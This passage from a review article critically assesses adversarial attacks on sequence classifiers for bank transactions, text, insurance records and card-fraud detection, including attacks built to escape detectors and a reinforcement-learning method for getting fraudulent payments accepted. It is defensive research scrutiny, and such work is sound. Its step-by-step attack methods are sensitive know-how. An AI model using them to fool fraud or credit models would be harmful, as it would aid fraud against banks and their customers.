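|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, age | Random walk | 0.229 | 0.37 | 0.477 | 3.79 | 0.494 |
| Bank, age | HotFlip | 0.020 | 0 | 0.120 | 4.83 | 0.319 |
| Bank, age | MCMC | 0.065 | 0.09 | 0.162 | 3.84 | 0.130 |
| Bank, age | CASCADA | 0.235 | 0.29 | 0.186 | 4.05 | 0.480 |
| Bank, gender | Random walk | 0.539 | 0.40 | 0.561 | 4.29 | 0.334 |
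| Bank, gender | HotFlip | 0.243 | 0.26 | 0.100 | 5.15 | 0.623 |
| Bank, gender | MCMC | 0.640 | 0.55 | 0.719 | 4.28 | 0.333 |
| Bank, gender | CASCADA | 0.361 | 0.32 | 0.198 | 4.49 | 0.426 |
| AG News | Random walk | 0.406 | 0.66 | 0.704 | 5.21 | 0.275 |
| AG News | HotFlip | 0.342 | 0.67 | 0.218 | 6.76 | 0.723 |
| AG News | MCMC | 0.452 | 0.72 | 0.757 | 5.16 | 0.271 |
| AG News | CASCADA | 0.422 | 0.62 | 0.385 | 6.29 | 0.495 |
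| Insurance | Random walk | 0.566 | 0.47 | 0.725 | 4.90 | 0.258 |
| Insurance | HotFlip | 0.778 | 0.92 | 0.464 | 6.75 | 0.372 |
| Insurance | MCMC | 0.364 | 0.29 | 0.695 | 4.50 | 0.194 |
| Insurance | CASCADA | 0.131 | 0.26 | 0.492 | 4.28 | 0.107 |

Fursov and colleagues concluded that CASCADA works better than the other attacks when judged on both perplexity and the fall in accuracy. The strongest support comes from the age data, where CASCADA lowered the target's accuracy by 29 percentage points while editing less than a fifth of each sequence, and HotFlip did not lower it at all. On the insurance data, CASCADA did less damage than any other attack. HotFlip had the highest NAD on every dataset except the age data, but it produced the most unusual sequences on all four datasets.

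The attacks are hard to compare because they made different numbers of edits. The researchers chose settings meant to equalise them, but on the gender data the share of tokens edited ranged from 10% for HotFlip to 72% for MCMC. Changing 72% of a cardholder's purchases arguably turns the history into another person's. The researchers also tried 599 combinations of settings on the gender data, and none gave both few edits and a large loss of accuracy.

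On the age data, HotFlip did not reduce accuracy, but its NAD was 0.32. NAD can't exceed the share of correctly labelled customers whose label changed, so at least 32% of the right answers became wrong. Unless one of the figures is a mistake, HotFlip must also have turned about as many wrong answers into right ones, which is why accuracy alone doesn't show the attack's effect.

On the insurance data, HotFlip lowered ROC AUC by 0.778, to at most 0.222, so the target model ranked most frauds below most honest patients. Only 1.5% of the 381,013 patients in the data were frauds. If the test records had the same proportion, hiding every fraud would lower accuracy by only 1.5 points, but HotFlip lowered it by 92. Nearly all of that loss would then come from honest patients whose altered records were labelled fraudulent, which few real attackers would want.

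An extra experiment on AG News restricted CASCADA to one type of edit. Accuracy fell by 61 points when the attack was supposed only to swap tokens, which is suspicious. TF-IDF scores ignore word order unless the features include word pairs, so a pure swap would leave the target's input unchanged. The attacker specifies the type of edit through an extra input to the decoder, but the decoder may have made other edits anyway. The same doubt applies to the finding that CASCADA did as much damage when restricted to adding words.

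The sample headlines give a better sense of the two methods than the scores do. HotFlip reused the same few words, turning "determined jones jumps into finals" into "arafat jones jumps into finals" and "nokia plots enterprise move" into "nokia plots economy economy". CASCADA turned the first headline into "ibm music jumps into mach", which has nothing to do with sport, so a classifier that no longer labels it as sport has not made a mistake. It turned the second into "nokia steers enterprise move", which is a good adversarial example if it fooled the target.

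### SamplingFool and DILMA

CASCADA has to compress a whole sequence into one vector, which loses some detail. The attacks in the DILMA study instead start from a masked language model trained on sequences from the domain. For each position in a sequence, the model outputs a separate set of probabilities covering every token in the vocabulary.

SamplingFool draws a token at each position from these probabilities, repeats this many times, and needs no gradient. Suppose a customer has ten purchases and the model keeps each with probability 0.9. About 35% of the draws will be identical to the original, 39% will differ in one purchase, and 26% will differ in two or more. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, which produces more edits. The attacker tests the draws on the substitute and keeps the one that fools it with the fewest edits.

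DILMA starts in the same way but then changes the language model itself, using the loss

$$L = \beta\,(1 - DL(x', x))^2 - \log(1 - C_y(x'))$$

Here $x$ is the original sequence and $x'$ the altered one. $C_y(x')$ is the substitute's probability for the true class, $DL$ is the learned edit distance, and $\beta$ sets how much the distance matters. The first term is zero when the estimated distance is exactly one edit, so the loss penalises both unchanged and heavily altered sequences. The second term falls as the substitute becomes less confident in the true class, from 2.30 when $C_y$ is 0.9 to 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.1.

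With $\beta = 1$, one edit that lowers $C_y$ to 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and three edits that lower it to 0.1 have a loss of 4.11. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss for the three edits drops to 0.51, so the attacker prefers them.

For each sequence, DILMA repeats five steps:

1. The attacker runs the sequence through the language model to get scores for every token at every position.
2. He draws an altered sequence with Gumbel-softmax, so that gradients can pass through the draw.
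3. He computes the substitute's probability for the true class, the estimated edit distance and the loss.
4. He computes the gradient of the loss and updates the language model's weights.
5. He draws an altered sequence from the updated model and stores it as a candidate.

In DILMA with sampling, the attacker draws several candidates per round instead of one. At the end, he chooses the candidate with the fewest edits among those that fool the substitute. If none fools it, he takes the one with the lowest probability for the true class. He restores the original weights before starting the next sequence.

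DILMA adjusts the network that produces a table of token probabilities, so what the network has learned about purchases or English still shapes the result. Each round of tuning can weaken that influence, because the loss has no term that directly rewards plausible sequences. The attack by Guo and colleagues, which appeared a year later, adjusts the probabilities themselves instead of a network that produces them.

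DILMA's language model fills existing positions, so the attack replaces tokens but does not insert them. This is a minor limitation for film reviews, but a cardholder can't replace past purchases. The bank results therefore apply to an attacker who can alter transaction records, or they serve as a test of the classifier's stability.

### Attacks before and after adversarial training

Fursov and colleagues ran these attacks on seven datasets. Four contained English text, including news headlines and questions. Two contained card transactions labelled by age group or gender, and one contained insurance records. For each dataset, the target was a GRU trained on all the data, and the substitute was a convolutional network trained on half of it. The researchers measured success by the form of NAD that divides each changed answer by its number of edits.

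To test a defence, they then added 5,000 adversarial examples with correct labels to the target's training data, retrained the target and attacked it again. On the gender data, NAD fell from 0.97 to 0.10 for HotFlip but only from 0.83 to 0.82 for DILMA with sampling. On AG News, it fell from 0.78 to 0.39 for HotFlip and from 0.59 to 0.54 for DILMA with sampling.

HotFlip was the stronger attack on both datasets before retraining. A NAD of 0.97 is possible only if HotFlip changed the classifier's answer for at least 94% of customers with a single edit. An attacker would have no reason to use DILMA against a bank that has never used adversarial training. After retraining, DILMA was much stronger than HotFlip on the gender data and moderately stronger on AG News.

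HotFlip tends to reuse the same words, which probably explains part of this. A classifier can learn from a few thousand examples to ignore "economy" in a headline, but the language model uses many more words. Another possible explanation is that the altered sequences really do resemble the other class, in which case retraining on them with the old label can't help much. Suppose men and women at this bank spend in similar ways, and changing one purchase is enough to make a typical man's record look like a typical woman's. Then no amount of retraining would let the classifier tell them apart reliably. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

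The researchers also tuned DILMA's settings by grid search to maximize NAD, the same measure they used to compare it with other attacks. This is a reasonable way to find out how well DILMA can do, but it may overstate how well DILMA would do for an attacker who can't check the results against the target.

### Insurance records

According to the DILMA study's abstract, the method works on bank transactions, health records and text. But on the insurance records, DILMA with sampling reached a NAD of only 0.06. CASCADA, the other new attack, also did worst in this medical domain.

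Because fraud is so rare, the target's accuracy of 99% on these records doesn't show that it was a strong classifier. The same imbalance makes the NAD of 0.06 hard to interpret. If 1.5% of the test records are fraudulent, hiding every fraud with a single edit would contribute only 0.015 to an attack's NAD, so at least three quarters of DILMA's score would have to come from honest patients. An insurer wants to know how many frauds an attacker could hide, which requires results for the fraudulent records alone rather than NAD over all patients.

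DILMA also did badly at avoiding detection. The researchers trained a second classifier to tell altered sequences from genuine ones, and described its performance against DILMA as only slightly better than chance. But on the insurance data, its ROC AUC was between 0.97 and 0.98, which is close to perfect.

The claim that DILMA resists detection does not hold in the medical domain. A language model that had learned which treatments go together should produce records that are harder to detect than these. The cause may be the medical language model itself or the tuning, which can push its output away from ordinary records.

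### Altered sentences

Fursov and colleagues also claimed that their method produces "semantically better samples". One altered question in the paper is "what is the novel between a bachelor and a play". It has the grammar of a question and uses common words, but nobody could answer it. The classifier has to identify the type of question, and the right label for this one is hard to determine.

This example reflects a weakness of the method more than bad luck. The words "novel" and "play" fit many of the same contexts as the words they replace, and the loss doesn't compare meanings. Its distance term counts edits, so a synonym and an antonym count the same. BAE and CLARE, which also take replacement words from a masked language model, have the same problem.

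### The text-only version of 2021

A year later, in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*, Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021) left out the bank and medical data and tested DILMA on a stronger text model, RoBERTa, a transformer trained on a large amount of English before it learns a particular task. The substitute was an LSTM trained on half the data. They found that updating only the last layers of the language model worked better than updating all of it. They also compared DILMA with and without the distance term, which they call DL.

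They also added three rival attacks. PWWS replaces words with synonyms from a dictionary, while TextBugger and DeepWordBug change characters inside words. The four datasets were AG News, DSTC (requests to a dialogue system, sorted by what the user wants), and two collections of film-review sentences, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. The table gives NAD before and after adversarial training on 5,000 examples.

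| Attack | DSTC | AG News | Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0.156 / 0.034 | 0.017 / 0.012 | 0.071 / 0.054 | 0.120 / 0.077 |
| HotFlip | 0.090 / 0.084 | 0.015 / 0.009 | 0.034 / 0.011 | 0.023 / 0.001 |
| PWWS | 0.142 / 0.025 | 0.018 / 0.011 | 0.102 / 0.072 | 0.156 / 0.068 |
| TextBugger | 0.098 / 0.023 | 0.015 / 0.009 | 0.066 / 0.059 | 0.066 / 0.041 |
| SamplingFool | 0.218 / 0.113 | 0.015 / 0.004 | 0.040 / 0.022 | 0.137 / 0.126 |
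| DILMA | 0.237 / 0.111 | 0.023 / 0.003 | 0.045 / 0.016 | 0.190 / 0.154 |
| DILMA with DL | 0.241 / 0.131 | 0.022 / 0.004 | 0.052 / 0.020 | 0.208 / 0.172 |

DILMA with DL was the best attack on DSTC and SST-2, both before and after retraining. On Rotten Tomatoes, PWWS was about twice as good before retraining and more than three times as good after it. On AG News, retraining cut the NAD of both DILMA variants by more than 80%, and all four rival attacks did better afterwards. Fursov and colleagues describe DILMA as resistant to adversarial training, which fits the SST-2 results well but does not fit the AG News results.

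Repeated words don't fully explain the AG News result. Plain DILMA's texts were more repetitive than the originals, with the ratio of distinct word pairs to total words falling from 0.69 to 0.63. But the ratio stayed at 0.69 for DILMA with DL, and retraining weakened that attack almost as much.

Much of DILMA's strength seems to come from drawing many candidates and keeping the best, rather than from gradient updates to its language model. SamplingFool, which never updates the language model, scored 0.218 on DSTC, compared with 0.237 for plain DILMA, and did slightly better than plain DILMA after retraining. Updating the model made more difference on SST-2, where SamplingFool scored 0.137 and plain DILMA 0.190.

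Measured by accuracy, DILMA looks more effective. Plain DILMA lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 95% to 82% on AG News, from 89% to 57% on DSTC, from 94% to 57% on SST-2 and from 89% to 77% on Rotten Tomatoes. The paper's dataset description gives lower accuracies for the target model, such as 87% on AG News. These match the figures in the 2020 study, which used a different target model, and were probably carried over from it. The 2022 journal version still gives 95% as the accuracy on AG News before the attack.

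The gap between the two measures on AG News implies a lot of editing. If accuracy fell by 13 points, at least 13% of the answers changed, and a NAD of 0.023 then means that each change contributed at most 0.18 on average. This is consistent with five to six edits per successful attack. The paper gives the average length of these texts as 6.6 words, which would make most of the successful examples complete rewrites. If that length is also left over from 2020 and the texts were longer, the rewriting was less drastic, but still far more than the single edit that the loss is designed to produce.

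In 2020, DILMA with sampling had a NAD of 0.59 on AG News against the GRU, about 25 times the figure against RoBERTa. RoBERTa may be harder to fool with a few words, but the two tests also used different substitute models and language models, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to RoBERTa.

The detector's results were again mixed. Against DILMA with DL, its ROC AUC was 0.73 on AG News, 0.43 on DSTC, 0.65 on SST-2 and 0.52 on Rotten Tomatoes. HotFlip was at least as hard to detect on most of the datasets, with values between 0.43 and 0.59, which the researchers attribute to HotFlip making smaller changes. This result contradicts the abstract's claim that DILMA is hard to defend against and other attacks are not.

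This version also added a human evaluation, in which crowd workers labelled 200 sentences from SST-2 after each of five attacks. Five workers labelled each sentence, and the majority label was correct about 70% of the time for every attack, including 72% for HotFlip and 70% for DILMA. With 200 sentences, a two-point gap could easily be chance, so the test doesn't support the abstract's claim that DILMA outperforms its competitors in human evaluation.

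The workers' 70% is also hard to assess because the paper doesn't report their accuracy on the original sentences, though it used that accuracy to check their work. RoBERTa labelled 92% of HotFlip's SST-2 sentences correctly, 20 points more than the workers did. Either the workers were careless or many of these sentences were hard to label even before the attack. The workers labelled 70% of DILMA's sentences correctly and RoBERTa 57%, so at least some of RoBERTa's errors there were real.

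In the paper's samples, DILMA sometimes preserves the meaning of a text and sometimes changes it. It changed "could you help me call a cab to the airport?" to "could you help me find a taxi to the airport?", which asks for the same thing. But it also changed "flat, misguided comedy" to "witty and misguide good comedy". A person would probably label the second version positive too, so a classifier that does so is not necessarily wrong.

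### What had to be rebuilt for each domain

In these studies, "the same attack" means the same procedure and loss. In 2020, Fursov and colleagues used one language model for all the text datasets but trained a separate one for each of the others, even though the age and gender datasets both consist of card transactions. Each dataset also needed its own target classifier and substitute classifier, with thousands of labelled examples to train them.

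The altered sequences transferred between models trained on the same task. Those made with an LSTM also fooled a logistic regression, and those made with a convolutional network also fooled a GRU. No one tested sequences altered to fool a bank's model on a model of headlines or insurance claims. Such a test would first need a way to translate between vocabularies, because a token such as 4814_1030_3 has no counterpart in a headline.

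The two studies show that someone with enough data can rebuild the attack in a new domain without redesigning it, but must measure how well it works each time. With the same loss and the same kind of target, DILMA with sampling scored 0.83 on customers' gender and 0.06 on insurance fraud.

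## Experiments on bank transactions

CASCADA and DILMA both rewrite purchases that the bank has already recorded, which an ordinary customer can't do. In their 2021 bank study, Fursov and colleagues also tested attacks that only add a few purchases to the end of the record. They ran these attacks with and without access to the target model and checked whether success depends on the amount spent.

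The four datasets came from three financial institutions. In Age 1 and Age 2, the classifier assigns each client to one of four age groups. In one of the other two datasets, it predicts whether a client will leave the bank, and in the other, whether a client will default on a consumer loan. For each purchase, the classifier receives a merchant code and an amount, with amounts sorted into 100 equal-sized bins.

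| Dataset | Clients | Merchant codes | Average history | Target accuracy | Substitute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | 29,973 | 187 | 86.0 | 56% | 55% |
| Age 2 | 6,886 | 409 | 42.5 | 66% | 68% |
| Client leaving | 5,000 | 344 | 48.4 | 67% | 64% |
| Credit scoring | 332,216 | 400 | 268.0 | 86% | 83% |

These accuracies are for GRUs, which served as both target and substitute in the main experiments. The substitute had about half as much training data as the target but was about equally accurate.

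The paper's figures for the scoring data are inconsistent. Its total of 3.1 million transactions works out to about nine per client, not 268. Adding six purchases would lengthen a history of nine transactions by two thirds but would only slightly change a history of 268.

### How the append attacks work

The append attacks build on a version of FGSM for tokens. The attacker picks a purchase at random, moves its embedding one step in the direction that increases the substitute model's error, and replaces the purchase with the real token nearest to the new point. Suppose the current token is at (1, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −1). FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so a step of size 1 leads to (2, 0). If the other tokens are at (2, 1) and (1, −1), the nearest is (2, 1). HotFlip would choose (1, −1), because it takes the dot product of the gradient and the displacement to each token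 and picks the token with the largest result.

Concat FGSM adds a fixed number of random purchases to the end of the history and applies these steps only to them. The sequential version adds and adjusts one purchase at a time, so, like greedy search, it can miss purchases that work only in combination. The simultaneous version adds several random purchases and replaces them together, so it can choose each replacement in light of the others.

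Concat SamplingFool chooses the purchases to add the same way SamplingFool chooses replacements. Its sequential version adds one purchase at a time, each time the one that most lowers the probability of the correct class.

Another attack, LM FGSM, replaces existing purchases but rejects any replacement that makes the history too improbable. It measures this by perplexity, which for a sequence of $n$ tokens is

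$$\mathrm{PP}(x) = P(x_1, \ldots, x_n)^{-1/n}$$

where $P$ is the probability that a language model trained on purchases gives to the whole sequence. If the model gives three successive purchases probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, their product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 10. LM FGSM takes the nearest token that keeps perplexity below a chosen threshold.

### Results with and without the target model

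The table gives adversarial accuracy, with the black-box result first and the white-box result second. The black-box attacker never queries the target. Concat SamplingFool added two purchases and Concat FGSM added four, except on the scoring data, where both added six. The researchers report averaging over 1,000 sequences, so chance could move a figure near 0.5 by about three percentage points.

| Attack | Age 1 | Age 2 | Client leaving | Credit scoring |
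|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamplingFool | 0.45 / 0.07 | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.69 / 0.50 | 0.78 / 0.79 |
| FGSM | 0.49 / 0.00 | 0.21 / 0.01 | 0.47 / 0.09 | 0.67 / 0.02 |
| LM FGSM | 0.50 / 0.01 | 0.20 / 0.03 | 0.44 / 0.11 | 0.67 / 0.04 |
| Concat SamplingFool | 0.49 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.73 / 0.80 |
| Concat FGSM | 0.47 / 0.00 | 0.19 / 0.05 | 0.46 / 0.35 | 0.44 / 0.14 |

The gradient attacks worked much better with access to the target model. On Age 1, FGSM changed every answer when the attacker had the target model and 51% when the attacker had only the substitute. On the scoring data, six purchases chosen by Concat FGSM changed 86% of the answers with access and 56% without. The perplexity limit barely weakened the attack, since LM FGSM and plain FGSM had nearly the same results everywhere.

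A better search probably wouldn't help the black-box attacker much. Fursov and colleagues report that their attacks did about as well as a greedy attack that tries tokens by brute force. Both attacks search for weaknesses in the substitute model, and the target model evidently doesn't have all of them, even though it was trained for the same task on data from the same bank.

When attackers had no access to the bank's model, adding purchases worked about as well as replacing them, and on the scoring data Concat FGSM did much better than FGSM. So letting customers only add purchases does little by itself to protect the bank against these attacks.

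Fursov and colleagues overstate these results when they write that changing no more than two tokens on average fools a model with a probability of at least 0.8. Among the black-box attacks, only sequential Concat SamplingFool on Age 2 achieved this, changing 88% of the answers with two added purchases. Within the same two-token limit, no black-box attack changed more than 55% of the answers on Age 1 or 45% on the client-leaving data. On the scoring data, every black-box attack made more than five edits on average. The white-box results come closer to the claim, where LM FGSM changed 97% of the answers on Age 2 with 2.13 edits on average.

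The table doesn't give the target's accuracy after the attack either, because the formula for adversarial accuracy compares predictions before and after the attack. On Age 1, the target classified 56% of clients correctly, and black-box Concat FGSM left 47% of its predictions unchanged. Its accuracy after the attack could be anywhere from 3%, if all the wrong predictions stayed the same, to 91%, if they were all corrected. An attack that aims to lower the score of the correct class is unlikely to produce an accuracy near 91%, but the formula allows it. The range is narrower for scoring, which has only two classes. With an initial accuracy of 86% and 44% of predictions unchanged, the accuracy after the attack is between 30% and 58%.

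Many of the changed predictions were probably borderline already. On Age 2, black-box Concat FGSM changed 81% of the predictions, but the target's average confidence fell by only seven percentage points. Fursov and colleagues also note that the attacks work best on borderline cases. This isn't very reassuring for a lender, because borderline applicants have the most to gain from a small change in their score.

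Neither results table shows how many predictions change when a client adds purchases at random. If a few random purchases also changed a large share of the age predictions, the results would be stronger evidence that the classifier is unstable than that the attack is clever.

On the customer churn data, longer transaction histories were harder to attack and needed more added purchases before the classifier's prediction changed. A new customer's record should therefore be easier to manipulate than that of someone who has used the same card for years.

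### The cost of an added purchase

An attack that required expensive purchases would appeal to few people, so Fursov and colleagues tested whether large amounts are necessary. They used Concat FGSM to add one purchase to each Age 1 history and varied the limit on the purchase amount. They give the limits without a currency.

| Limit on the amount | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
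|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accuracy | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

One purchase of at most 300 changed 91% of the model's answers, compared with 96% when the limit was 100,000. Fursov and colleagues conclude that the amount makes no difference and that the model gets most of its information from the merchant code. The first claim is slightly overstated, since limits of 5,000 and 10,000 gave 99%. But the success rate doesn't rise steadily with the limit. It was lower at 1,000 than at 300, even though a limit of 1,000 allows every purchase that a limit of 300 does, so the drop must come from the search and not the spending limit.

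A success rate of 91% with one purchase is hard to reconcile with the black-box result for the same dataset, in which four purchases changed only 53% of the predictions. It is much closer to the white-box result, in which four purchases changed every prediction. The paper doesn't state whether the attacker in the money test had access to the target model, and its appendix says only that most of the experiments were black-box. Another possible explanation is that the test used a convolutional target, against which the same attack succeeded 98% of the time without access. Either way, the table is evidence that a cheap purchase can be as effective as an expensive one, but not that a customer without access to the bank's model could change 91% of its predictions with one purchase.

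The study also didn't repeat the money test on the scoring data, where a customer would have the clearest reason to pay for an attack. Amounts may matter more there, because large cash withdrawals or a sudden drop in spending could be informative about default in a way they aren't about age.

### Retraining and detection

Fursov and colleagues tested two defences, adversarial training and a separate detector. On Age 2, retraining on about 15,000 adversarial examples was enough to make the model robust to most of the attacks, taken one at a time, but SamplingFool still worked to some extent. Fifteen thousand is a lot of examples for a target model trained on about 4,500 clients.

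They judged the recovery by comparing adversarial accuracy with the model's ordinary accuracy, which was 66% on this dataset. If they used their printed formula for adversarial accuracy, a model could reach 66% even if the attack still changed a third of its answers. If they counted correct answers, as their verbal definition says, reaching 66% would be a full recovery.

The detector was another GRU. The table gives its accuracy on equal numbers of altered and genuine histories, so guessing would score 0.5.

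| Attack | Type of edit | Age 1 | Age 2 | Client leaving | Credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamplingFool | Replaces | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.661 | 0.422 |
| FGSM | Replaces | 0.493 | 0.946 | 0.800 | 0.953 |
| Concat SamplingFool | Adds | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.967 | 0.988 |
| Concat FGSM | Adds | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 1.000 |

The attacks that a customer could carry out are therefore the easiest for a bank to detect. SamplingFool is much harder to detect, but only someone who can alter the bank's records could use it, and a person with that access may have simpler ways to commit fraud.

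The number of edits poorly predicts how easy an attack is to detect. On Age 1, SamplingFool replaced about 13 purchases per history and the detector's accuracy was no better than chance, while Concat SamplingFool added two purchases and the detector's accuracy was 99.8%.

Concat FGSM is easy to detect because it keeps reusing a few merchant codes. On Age 1, it used about 15 of the 187 codes, and only 11% of the added purchases had a code that already appeared in the client's history. The altered histories had a perplexity of 17.76, compared with 7.49 when the researchers picked tokens completely at random.

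Concat SamplingFool's poor result is harder to explain, since it takes its purchases from a language model. Its perplexity was 6.01, closer to that of random tokens than to SamplingFool's 4.28. This may be because a masked language model can use the purchases on both sides when it fills a gap in the middle of a history, but only the earlier ones when it fills a place at the end.

These detectors would be less useful to a bank than their accuracy suggests, because few of its clients are attackers. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 99% of genuine histories and 99% of altered ones, and one client in 1,000 has altered their history. Among 100,000 clients, the detector would flag 99 of the 100 attackers and 999 honest clients. The bank could review all the flagged clients by hand, but it could hardly refuse them all loans.

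Each detector also had examples of the attack it was supposed to catch, whereas a real attacker can change methods. Zaytsev and colleagues later set up a competition between attackers and defenders of a credit-default model. Tests under realistic conditions are still rare. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that researchers still validate many defences on simplified benchmarks and that proprietary data make the results hard to reproduce.

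### Attacks designed to escape a detector

An attacker who expects a detector can train one of his own and include it in the search. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, did this for time series, in which each observation is a number, not a category such as a merchant code. They changed the repeated FGSM step to

$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^t}\left[L(f(x^t), y) - \alpha \log D(x^t)\right]\right)$$

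Here $f$ is the classifier, $L$ is its error, and $D(x^t)$ is the detector's probability that the series has been altered. The second term grows as $D$ falls, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and a change would raise $L$ by 0.5 but also raise $D$ from 0.2 to 0.6. The second term would fall from 1.61 to 0.51, so the total would be lower and the attacker would do better without the change.

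The researchers first trained the detector on strong attacks. Whenever it was right more than 90% of the time, they made the attack 20% weaker and trained the detector further, so that it learned to detect smaller changes.

The experiments tested the attack on six public datasets with four kinds of neural network. Efficiency is one minus the classifier's F1 on altered series, and concealability is one minus the detector's F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged cases that are real and the share of real cases that are flagged. The ordinary attack averaged 0.861 for efficiency and 0.239 for concealability. The concealed attack averaged 0.744 and 0.878, so it fooled the classifier somewhat less often but usually escaped the detector. An earlier method, which only keeps the changes small and smooth, scored 0.618 and 0.641.

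The test favoured the attacker because the same detector guided the attack and measured concealability, and it had been trained only on ordinary attacks. A bank could keep its detector secret or retrain it on concealed examples. The method also worked poorly with SimBA, a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help.

Applying the idea to purchases would be harder because an attacker can't change a merchant code slightly. He could add the detector term when choosing tokens for Concat FGSM, which would steer him away from the 15 or so codes that make that attack obvious. It isn't clear how many effective purchases would be left. Sokerin and colleagues didn't test categorical data.

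### Changing the order and timing of events

In the 2021 bank study, the attacker chooses what to buy and how much to spend, but not when. Timing is central to marked temporal point processes, models that predict when the next event will occur and what type it will be, based on the events so far. Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes*, attacked such models by reordering the events and then adjusting their times to match the new order.

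A sequence of 50 events has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, too many for an attacker to try them all. Chakraborty and colleagues used a table of weights that specifies how much each original event contributes to each new position. They repeatedly rescaled the rows and columns until each added up to one, which gave an approximate reordering. Like Gumbel-softmax, this replaces a discrete choice with continuous weights, so gradients can be computed. A second network then shifted the event times, with a penalty for shifts that would undo the chosen order.

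The table gives the model's accuracy in predicting the type of the next event. Taobao is an online shopping platform.

| Dataset | No attack | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao | 43.70% | 15.97% | 9.21% |
| Twitter | 60.45% | 56.56% | 55.84% |
| Electricity | 92.95% | 91.87% | 87.96% |
| Health | 63.68% | 61.67% | 42.64% |

The attack was very effective on Taobao, but on each of the other datasets it lowered the target model's score by less than four points when the attacker had no access to that model. An outsider might achieve even less, since the black-box attacker mostly used a model trained on the same data as the target, with a different random seed.

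The models that Chakraborty and colleagues attacked predict the next event and don't classify whole sequences, so the results don't carry over directly to a credit model. A cardholder also couldn't do most of the reordering, because he can't change when he made past purchases. He can choose the order and timing of his next few purchases, but the researchers didn't test an attack limited to those.

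### Learning from accepted and declined payments

Unlike a loan applicant, someone with a stolen card usually can't see the cardholder's past transactions, but he learns at once whether the bank has accepted each payment. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, designed an attack for this situation using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. They object that earlier attacks on fraud detection required malware on the victim's device to read past transactions, which is far harder than stealing or cloning a card.

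The attack divides the features of a payment into those the fraudster controls (such as the amount), those he knows but can't change, and those he doesn't know, such as averages over the card's past use. In each round he does the following:

1. He feeds the known features into a small neural network, which returns the means and covariances of a normal distribution over the features he controls.
2. He draws values from that distribution and makes the payment.
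3. He records a reward of 1 if the bank accepts it and 0 if it declines.
4. He updates the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning method that limits how much each update can change the network's behaviour.

Every query is also a real fraud attempt, and a declined payment may get the card blocked. The fraudster therefore has to balance trying new patterns against repeating those that have worked. He has no reason to keep his payment similar to an existing one, because he is inventing it from scratch and the bank's investigators look at only the few payments that seem most suspicious. The number of edits, which defines success in the bank studies, is therefore irrelevant to him.

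The table shows the share of fraud attempts that succeeded among the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 on simulated card data. The last column shows results for the best version of mimicry, a simpler attack that draws values from a distribution fitted to genuine transactions.

| Fraud detector | Features under the attacker's control | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
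| Random forest | All | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest | Only those of the payment itself | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network | All | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network | Only those of the payment itself | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

A fraudster normally controls only the payment itself, so the second and fourth rows are the realistic ones. The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, resisted the attack well. It missed 18% of ordinary frauds, and the attacker raised this only to 28% after 4,000 attempts. The neural network missed nearly the same share of ordinary frauds (19%) but 97% of the attacker's, so a bank that compared the detectors only on ordinary frauds would not have seen this difference.

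The random forest did worse on a dataset of real card payments from 2013. When the attacker did not know half the features and could not control another quarter, 64% of the frauds succeeded against the random forest and 96% against the neural network. The publishers of the data had transformed the original features so that they could not be identified, so Lunghi and colleagues chose at random which features were unknown, known but outside the attacker's control, or controllable.

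In the realistic case, an attacker facing the neural network would have about 120 of 4,000 payments declined, half of them within the first 300 payments. If he lost a card each time a payment was declined, he would need a large supply of stolen cards to get started. Against the random forest, he would have about 2,900 payments declined.

The detectors in these experiments classified single payments using numerical features, and half of the payments in the data were fraudulent, a far higher share than any bank sees. Lunghi and colleagues say that the attack is no immediate threat to real systems, partly because it can't handle categorical variables. It draws values from a normal distribution, which can generate a payment amount but not a merchant type such as petrol station or pharmacy.

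## A tournament between attackers and defenders of a credit-default model

In most studies so far, the same researchers chose the attack, the target and the defence. A defence can then look strong because nobody tried hard to beat it, and an attack because its target was easy. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that a contest between independent teams who all want to win simulates real attacks much better. They describe one on images that Google Brain organised in 2017, in which every attack ran against every defence.

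In early 2023, the Data Fusion Contest used this format for a bank's credit-default model. Zaytsev and colleagues analysed the results in a paper they revised in 2024. They write that participants in existing contests don't compete directly against each other. This overlooks the Google Brain contest, but they may well be right that nobody had tried the format with bank transactions.

### Rules and scoring

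The target was a GRU that reads a client's last 300 transactions and predicts default, defined as a debt at least 90 days overdue. The organisers trained it on 50,000 clients and gave participants the model and 7,080 labelled clients. They had raised the share of defaulters to 4% to make the modelling easier, so default is rarer in practice.

The rules on the organisers' page, Data Fusion Contest's *Contest legeng*, allowed an attacker to change the merchant code, the amount or both in up to ten of a client's 300 transactions. The new amount had to be within a set range for its merchant code. Attackers could not add or delete transactions, or change dates or currencies. These rules suit someone who can tamper with the bank's data rather than an ordinary cardholder.

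Attackers scored the fall in the model's ROC AUC. Defenders scored the harmonic mean of their model's ROC AUC on genuine and on altered data:

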